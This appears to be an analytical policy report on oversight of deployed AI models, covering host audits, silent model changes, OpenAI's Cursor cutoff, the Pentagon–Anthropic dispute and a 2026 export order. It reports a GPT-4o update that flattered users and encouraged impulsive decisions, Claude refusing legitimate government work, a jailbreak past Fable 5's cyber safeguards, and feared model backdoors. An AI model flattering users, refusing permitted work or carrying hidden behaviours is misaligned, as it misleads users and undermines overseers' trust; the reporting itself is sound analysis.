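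Heim and colleagues would limit checks to the few large companies that rent enough chips to build or run the most advanced models, and hosts could report only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits answer much of CDT's complaint, but only for this narrower proposal, since the 2024 rule would have covered all foreign customers. Foreign companies may also distrust any American host that keeps such records, because American authorities can demand them.

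A developer could avoid the checks by moving to a country that has none. Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight. They acknowledge that this could harm the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in making the chips.

Developers that own their data centres pose a harder problem, because no independent host stands between them and the regulator. Biden's order required owners to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The 20,000 chips in the example do useful work at less than a tenth of that rate, so a developer could train a model above the 10^26 threshold on its own machines without having to report the machines themselves. For such cases, Heim and colleagues propose whistleblower protection and inspections, which would give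 inspectors the work that the proposal otherwise leaves to hosts.

Even a host that is separate from the developer may not be independent of it. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon in Anthropic, so each gains when its partner releases models quickly. Heim and colleagues see unusually strong incentives for such pairs to collude on false reports, and they suggest outside scrutiny, licences for hosts and limits on the closest partnerships. A host that builds its own models is also tempted to check rivals too strictly, since this could slow them down or reveal their plans. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not stop it from warning about Claude Fable 5, but regulators still have to consider what a host stood to gain from giving a warning or staying silent.

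## Changes to a model that its business users cannot see or refuse

The software firm that sells the insurer its claims program presumably tested the program first, but the results apply to the model as it was at the time. The developer and the host can each change how a model behaves without changing its name, and the firm may not learn of a change until a customer complains.

### What can change behind the name

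Most obviously, a developer can change the weights by training the model further and releasing the new version under the old name. It can also leave the weights alone and rewrite the system prompt, which is much quicker. A new safeguard, such as the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in 2026, can block requests that the model answered the day before. Routing can also affect the answers, because a large service runs many copies of a model on differently configured machines, and software decides which copy answers each request. The machines or the code running on them may also have a fault, possibly at only some hosts.

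A business can protect itself against new weights by asking for a fixed version, which developers offer under a dated name. For example, "gpt-5-2025-08-07" refers to one version of GPT-5, whereas "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT referred to several versions in succession. A dated name fixes the weights, but not the safeguards around them, the machine the model runs on, or the code that turns the model's calculations into words. The same prompt can also get different answers, because that code normally picks each word partly at random. A business that gets one strange answer therefore can't tell whether something has changed or the answer was due to chance.

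### Three faults in Claude

In August and September 2025, three faults made Claude's answers worse, and none came from new weights. Anthropic was serving Claude on three kinds of chip, both directly and through Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains what went wrong in far more detail than such notices usually do.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some ordinary short requests to servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could take in very long documents. The answers from those servers were worse. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to those servers.

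The second fault was a configuration error that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on its own servers with Google's TPU chips. The model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions, and it made obvious errors in code. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The third had a longer history. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and separate code then chooses among the likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that this code occasionally dropped the most likely token. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they produced different answers for which token was most likely. Engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. They didn't know that it had also been hiding an error in a shortcut for finding likely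 tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak, from 12 August | Under 0.0004% of requests, 27 August to 16 September |
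| Stray characters and code errors | Opus 4 and 4.1, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September; no share published | None | None |
| Likely tokens dropped | Haiku 3.5 until 4 September; probably Opus 3 until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4; no share published | None | None |

At each platform's worst moment, about 1,600 of every 10,000 Sonnet 4 requests made directly to Anthropic went to the wrong servers, compared with about 18 on Bedrock and most likely none on Vertex AI. The effects also varied among users of the same platform, because once the routing software had sent a user to the wrong server, it tended to send that user's follow-up questions there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

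This explains why the complaints were hard to reconcile. One user reported Thai characters, another said that Claude had become vaguely worse, and a third, on Bedrock, had no problem. Each could reasonably think the others mistaken. To Anthropic, the complaints looked like random variation with no single cause, and the company didn't at first connect the jump in complaints on 29 August with a traffic change that engineers considered routine.

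Anthropic's tests missed the faults because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its scores on standard tests stayed respectable. Anthropic also tries changes on a small group of users first, but that did not expose the faults either. Privacy rules then slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly ones that nobody has reported. On Bedrock, Anthropic can't read them at all. Anthropic doesn't explain where its figure for Bedrock came from, though AWS could have supplied a count without sharing any prompts.

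A business customer would have struggled to do better. If the firm on Bedrock had sent 100 separate test prompts at the peak, the chance of at least one reaching a wrong server would have been roughly one in six, and the answer might still have looked fine.

Most of the delay seems to have happened because Anthropic did not know about the problem. Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month. Its early notices are harder to defend. On 9 September the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a status notice in which Anthropic said that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September, and that it had been resolved. This would have misled a firm that did most of its work on 31 August, though it may be a fair description of the month as a whole. On 12 September *Model output quality*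 (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Anthropic could see no continuing problems. According to the postmortem, however, engineers had only begun installing the routing repair on 4 September, and finished by 16 September on Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI and by 18 September on Bedrock.

Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, and customers cannot verify this. The company promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service and to build better tools for tracing complaints, but it did not promise to tell business customers about changes to routing or serving code. Even the repair for the third fault slightly changed which tokens the code considers, and Anthropic mentioned in a footnote that a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

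### The flattering GPT-4o

Between 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. It was at least the fifth major update in a year under the name GPT-4o, and this time OpenAI had changed the weights deliberately.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this change and others, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

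Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed before release that the updated GPT-4o "felt" slightly off. They worried mostly about its tone and style, and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave the users' ratings more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

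OpenAI didn't say which person or committee made that choice, only that "we decided to launch the model". It also didn't mention the joint board with Microsoft that had reviewed GPT-4, which may mean that updates of this size never went to that board. Outsiders can't tell whether whoever approved the release had heard the testers' concerns directly or had read a summary of good scores.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff were sure that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, users had therefore been given at least three configurations under one name: the old model, the new model, and the new model with the changed system prompt.

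OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the ratings looked good. It would add tests for flattery and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that it had put too little detail in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to list their known limitations, but it didn't extend that promise to businesses that build its models into their own software. OpenAI also didn't give users a right to keep the older version.

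### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

A developer can also stop supplying a model to one customer without changing the model. Cursor, a popular program for writing code with AI, is a downstream provider that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November.

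OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. According to OpenAI, Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both businesses. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of wrongdoing. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic.

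The contract is not public, so the notice it required can only be inferred. OpenAI said it had a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership and was giving the maximum notice the contract provided. That notice was 76 days. The proposed cutoff also fell exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, so the contract may have required any such cancellation to take effect within 90 days. These facts don't establish the minimum notice, and OpenAI might have been entitled to give Cursor much less. Cursor could choose an earlier date, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, but it had no evident right to a later one.

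The notice protected only the models Cursor already had. OpenAI said it would supply no future ones, and its next model, Astra, was then close to release. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor by opening an account with OpenAI and paying it directly. International Business Times, citing TipRanks, also listed access through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. These exceptions seem slightly inconsistent with OpenAI's stated worry, since the models' answers would still have passed through a program that SpaceX owned, though each programmer would have had a separate agreement that OpenAI could enforce.

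The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline (Clubic, *OpenAI fait volte-face*). On 2 December the companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the program, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). OpenAI says the agreement has stronger protections on the use of its models and their output. It hasn't published these protections, and neither company has disclosed the price (The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*).

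OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. The 76 days gave the companies time to negotiate, but Belo had no such period before it lost Claude for 15 hours over an apparent false positive.

### How much notice businesses now get

Developers make their clearest promises about retiring old models. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice for generally available models, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). On 11 June 2026 it announced that GPT-5 and several related models would stop working on 11 December. Dated versions and versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own data will stop working the same day. After that, requests for GPT-5 will return an error message.

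Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones instead of returning an error. Since 1 December 2026, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, as TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) had said it would. If the insurer's claims program ran on the old Gemini, it would keep working, but its answers, speed and cost would change. An error would be more disruptive, but someone would notice it. After a redirect, the program could assess claims by a new standard for weeks before anyone at the insurer realised.

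Anthropic publishes dates before which it won't retire a model, but these don't commit it to a particular retirement date. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude, so a business that checks only Anthropic's page may have the wrong date.

Firms may also have less than six months to prepare, because the suggested replacement can change. In mid-November TecAdmin listed GPT-6.1 Sol among OpenAI's replacements for the GPT-5 family. By 1 December it listed GPT-6.2 Sol for GPT-5 itself. A firm that had just finished testing GPT-6.1 Sol might have to decide whether to test the newer model too. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input.

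These schedules list when a model will be withdrawn, but they don't cover a new safeguard, a rewritten system prompt or a change in routing while the model is still on sale. The European Union's AI Act separately requires developers to give downstream providers some information about their models.

Developers have a reasonable case against promising advance notice of every change. If OpenAI had been required to give customers a week's notice before changing GPT-4o's instructions, people relying on it for personal advice would have received flattering answers for another week. Advance notice of a safeguard is even riskier because it gives attackers time to exploit a weakness before it is fixed, and a precise description of what a new classifier blocks helps them find wording that it misses.

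But a developer could still announce a change promptly after making it. It might tell customers that it tightened its cybersecurity safeguards at noon on Tuesday and that they should expect more refusals, without saying which prompts now fail. Attackers would learn little more from this than they can by sending the same prompts every day, and the software firm would know not to spend a week looking for the fault in its own code. Anthropic had no such security reason to keep quiet about its traffic change of 29 August, but nobody there realised that it mattered.

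Deciding when to announce a change is harder when several hosts run the same model. Anthropic's routing fix reached Bedrock two weeks after engineers first deployed it elsewhere. If the fix had closed a security hole, announcing it on the first day could have led attackers to target Bedrock, where the hole was still open. In that case, the developer could reasonably delay the public announcement until every host had installed the fix, provided it told the hosts immediately.

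A firm that has spent months testing one version of a model has good reason to refuse a new one that is only meant to be friendlier or faster. But if customers could also refuse new safeguards, anyone using the model for break-ins would keep the version with the old ones.

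## The Pentagon and Anthropic's dispute over command of a deployed model

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had more bargaining power than most business customers, who have to accept a developer's terms or go without its model. In early 2026 it told Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to cut the company off from federal work and from every defence contractor. The lawsuits that followed produced sworn evidence about what a developer can do to a model once it runs on a military network.

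### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic gave these users a looser usage policy than its commercial one. By January 2026 the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

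For two years the Pentagon did not treat these two limits as a security risk. One of its agencies granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

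Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger to national security by designating the company a supply chain risk, or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

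Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he signed formal decisions under two procurement laws. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to contractors' defence work.

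Talks continued. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment two days earlier, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on the draft contract.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because it had to challenge the two procurement laws separately. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against nearly all of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law meant for adversaries who sabotage military systems. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to end its contracts lawfully and buy from someone else.

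The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the designation. The court weighed one company's financial losses against having courts manage military technology "during an active military conflict", in a four-page ruling quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The judges upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

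The courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. The law in Lin's case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might do so or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think Congress had meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

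The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in defence work, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures. Contractors need not remove Claude from defence work until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

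### What Anthropic could do to Claude on a military network

At first, the Pentagon described Anthropic as having a great deal of technical control over Claude. In his risk assessment of 2 March, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also raised the possibility of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data. In a sworn declaration on 17 March, he said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

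Anthropic's head of public sector work and its chief science officer gave a very different account under oath. They said Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it hands the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. After that, it can't access the deployed model, change it or shut it down, and it can't read the Pentagon's prompts. According to them, the model does not change on its own because its weights stay fixed. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

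The government offered no evidence against this. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the shut-off claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers had told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Michael may have assumed that Anthropic could cut off Claude Gov as easily as it later cut off Belo, a commercial customer. Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had shown it the assessment before the designation.

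An update needs the Pentagon's approval. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the cloud hosts and the Pentagon each test it by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. In the order, Lin describes the hosts as testers but doesn't say whether their contracts let them reject a model that the Pentagon wants. In practice, a host could refuse to install the model on its own machines, and the Pentagon could reject a model that the host had passed.

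Anthropic therefore can't switch off the copy of the model that the Pentagon runs, but its training still shapes how that copy behaves. A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them on a network that its developer can't reach. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

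The D.C. Circuit majority relied on this kind of influence. It upheld the designation because Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations, even assuming the company could not alter a deployed model. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence included the refusals at one agency, apparently the CDC. Those refusals show that training can block legitimate government work, but they are weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which Anthropic had adapted to refuse such work less often.

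### The Pentagon's case against a supplier's veto

Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would "hold any veto power" over his department. Elected leaders and the officers under them answer for military decisions, not a company's executives. A commander also needs to know before an operation that a tool will work. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argued that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a mission-critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves the military uncertain.

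The Pentagon pointed to two events as signs that Anthropic wanted such a veto. Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet RedState, reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

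The courts' accounts of the second event are hard to reconcile. According to Steptoe's summary, the judges in Washington relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. Lin found that the record did not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. She also treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection. The executive's question could reasonably have worried an officer, but Anthropic took no step to stop the use.

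The telephone call would have been a real constraint, but only a contractual one. If officers under attack wanted Claude to direct drones that fire without a person approving each shot, Anthropic's terms would require them to phone the company first. If they went ahead without calling, Anthropic would have no technical means of stopping them and would not know unless someone told it. It could later sue or decline to supply the next model. Claude might refuse the task because of its training, but the Pentagon could find this out beforehand by testing it on the same task. The Pentagon was therefore right that Anthropic wanted a say over some operations that might be lawful, but Anthropic would have that say only if the Pentagon kept its promise.

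The Pentagon's later argument, that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future model, is harder to dismiss on technical grounds. Anthropic's own tests missed the serving faults of August 2025, and a rare, deliberately hidden behaviour would be even harder to find. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every developer's models, as the government conceded in California. The "any lawful use" clause would not have prevented sabotage, since a contract would not deter a company willing to sabotage its own product. Government lawyers said the concern existed regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights, and Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation just by agreeing to the clause.

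### Anthropic's case for setting limits

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about them than the user intended. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that he based his proposals on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not second-guessing its military expertise.

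The argument about weapons is mainly technical. A developer sees training results and early failures that its customers don't, so its warning that a model isn't ready deserves weight. The Pentagon could test that warning by running Claude in simulated combat, then publish or share the error rates. A later model might be good enough to remove the objection. The Pentagon knows more than Anthropic about the weapons, the targets and the other safeguards around them, so neither party could judge the whole system's reliability alone.

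Better engineering would not settle the argument about mass surveillance, because a more accurate model would make the surveillance more effective and give people who think it is wrong more reason to object. Anthropic's claim was moral and political, and its technical knowledge gives it no special authority over what the law should permit. Like any supplier, it may still decline to sell, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

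Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little at first. The two sides still disagreed about who would interpret the limits in doubtful cases, and what would happen if the law or the Pentagon's plans changed.

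Anthropic's limits also gave the public less protection than the dispute might suggest. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Training can make a model refuse an explicit request to spy on Americans. Training helps much less when an analyst asks Claude to match two lists of names and phone numbers, because the request looks the same whether the people are foreign suspects or American protesters.

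### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

Anthropic's loss of its place benefited its rival OpenAI, which announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. In an internal memo of 27 February, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". The news site The Information later published the memo, and the government relied on it in court, but Lin found nothing to suggest that officials knew of it when they made the designation.

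Lin's order does not specify where OpenAI's models run under the agreement, who operates the safety layer, or which uses the contract forbids. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every contract for AI services, so the agreement presumably permits any lawful use. In that case, surveillance law and the Pentagon's rules on weapons supply most of the limits, unless the contract adds its own. Congress or the Pentagon can remove those legal limits by changing the rules, whereas Anthropic's two limits would have stayed in force until the parties amended the contract.

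The value of a safety layer depends on who runs it. If OpenAI runs the layer on servers it controls, the company can block requests as they arrive. It would then have more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov, even though the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking a veto. If the Pentagon or its host runs the layer, they can loosen it or switch it off, and OpenAI may never find out. A developer with a loosely worded contract could therefore have more practical control than one whose contract sets strict limits, if it keeps control of the servers.

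### What a developer can learn from a network it cannot see

Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives prompts a risk score. The tool can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If Claude Gov wrongly linked an American traveller to a foreign suspect, an analyst might notice the mistake and the Pentagon might have a record, but Anthropic would see neither the mistake nor the record. The risk score might also be low, because an ordinary prompt can produce a wrong answer.

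Anthropic would have to learn of the mistake indirectly. It can test the model before delivery and look for similar faults in commercial versions of Claude, though military users may ask for things that no business does. The Pentagon's testers can send it feedback. Contractors and journalists may reveal details of an operation, but the executive who asked a contractor about one helped to convince the Pentagon that Anthropic could not be trusted. Other companies may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their models.

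Anthropic told the court that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had given it only positive feedback on Claude's performance. This is good evidence that Claude was useful to them but poor evidence that nobody broke the two limits, since an official who was pleased with a forbidden use would have no reason to complain.

Secrecy is only part of the reason Anthropic knows so little. The company has a Top Secret facility clearance, so the Pentagon could show some incidents to cleared employees. It could also send Anthropic counts of high risk scores, or recreate a failure with invented names for study on an ordinary computer. Anthropic would then have to train a replacement model and wait for the hosts and the Pentagon to test it. Until the Pentagon approved the replacement, only the Pentagon and those running the machines for it could withdraw the faulty model. In June, by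 contrast, Anthropic could ask AWS to cut off commercial users of Fable 5 when an export order required it.

A Senate bill would address incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. If only the developer had to report incidents, a company in Anthropic's position could report only those that the Pentagon, a host or a contractor had told it about.

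## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. It couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The order followed a warning from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, ran Fable 5 for its own cloud customers, and had found a way around the model's safeguards.

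### What officials knew before the launch

American officials had been dealing with this family of models for months. In April Anthropic gave an earlier version to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Microsoft among the first 12, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. It called the programme Project Glasswing. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). Citing The Washington Post, they report that one of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut the company off when asked, but the episode damaged officials' trust. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable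 5 came out and before Amazon gave its warning.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests, which is why Anthropic was willing to sell it to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities.

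Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and nobody objected. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, quotes a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release. The first account is easier to believe, because officials had no formal approval to give. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that an executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary arrangement for testing new models and had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

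### Amazon's warning

Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got the model to give information about cyberattacks that its safeguards should have blocked. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a prearranged call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The two men spoke the same day, according to Herrera and Nolan, whose sources were familiar with Amazon. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

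*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Both accounts could be true if officials had asked earlier and Jassy answered when he had the chance. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and place this before Jassy's call, though they give neither a time nor a source. Other evidence fits this account. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. The government had given it only verbal evidence, so the copy presumably came from Amazon. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*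 that Anthropic had privately sent her the report for comment and that nobody had expected an export order. Anthropic can't have known more than two days before the government did, because Amazon was testing the newly released model.

At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which did not name them or describe what they reported. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, and CyberScoop mentioned a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. These reports should not be counted as separate confirmations, because Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. The other companies may have been repeating Amazon's result or expressing a general worry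 about Mythos.

Amazon had little to gain from a shutdown. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic had promised to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, and the order took Fable 5 away from Amazon's own customers, as The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026) noted. A warning from a company with those interests deserves more trust than one from a rival developer. Amazon also had reason to be cautious as the host, since someone could have used a jailbroken Fable 5 on its machines to attack other companies. But its financial interests don't show whether the finding was serious. Amazon could also have suspended Fable 5 on Bedrock, but no account describes it doing so before the order.

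### The 90-minute deadline

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ on when officials set a deadline and what it was for. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" it did not explain. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* links the 90-minute deadline to the written order, which Anthropic says it received at 5:21 p.m.

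Axios's version, in which the deadline came before the letter, is more likely. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. If the 90 minutes had started with the letter, Anthropic would have missed the deadline by about three hours, and nobody has reported that officials complained. Herrera and Nolan also put the deadline before the letter. Officials therefore seem to have given Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models voluntarily, then issued the order after it declined.

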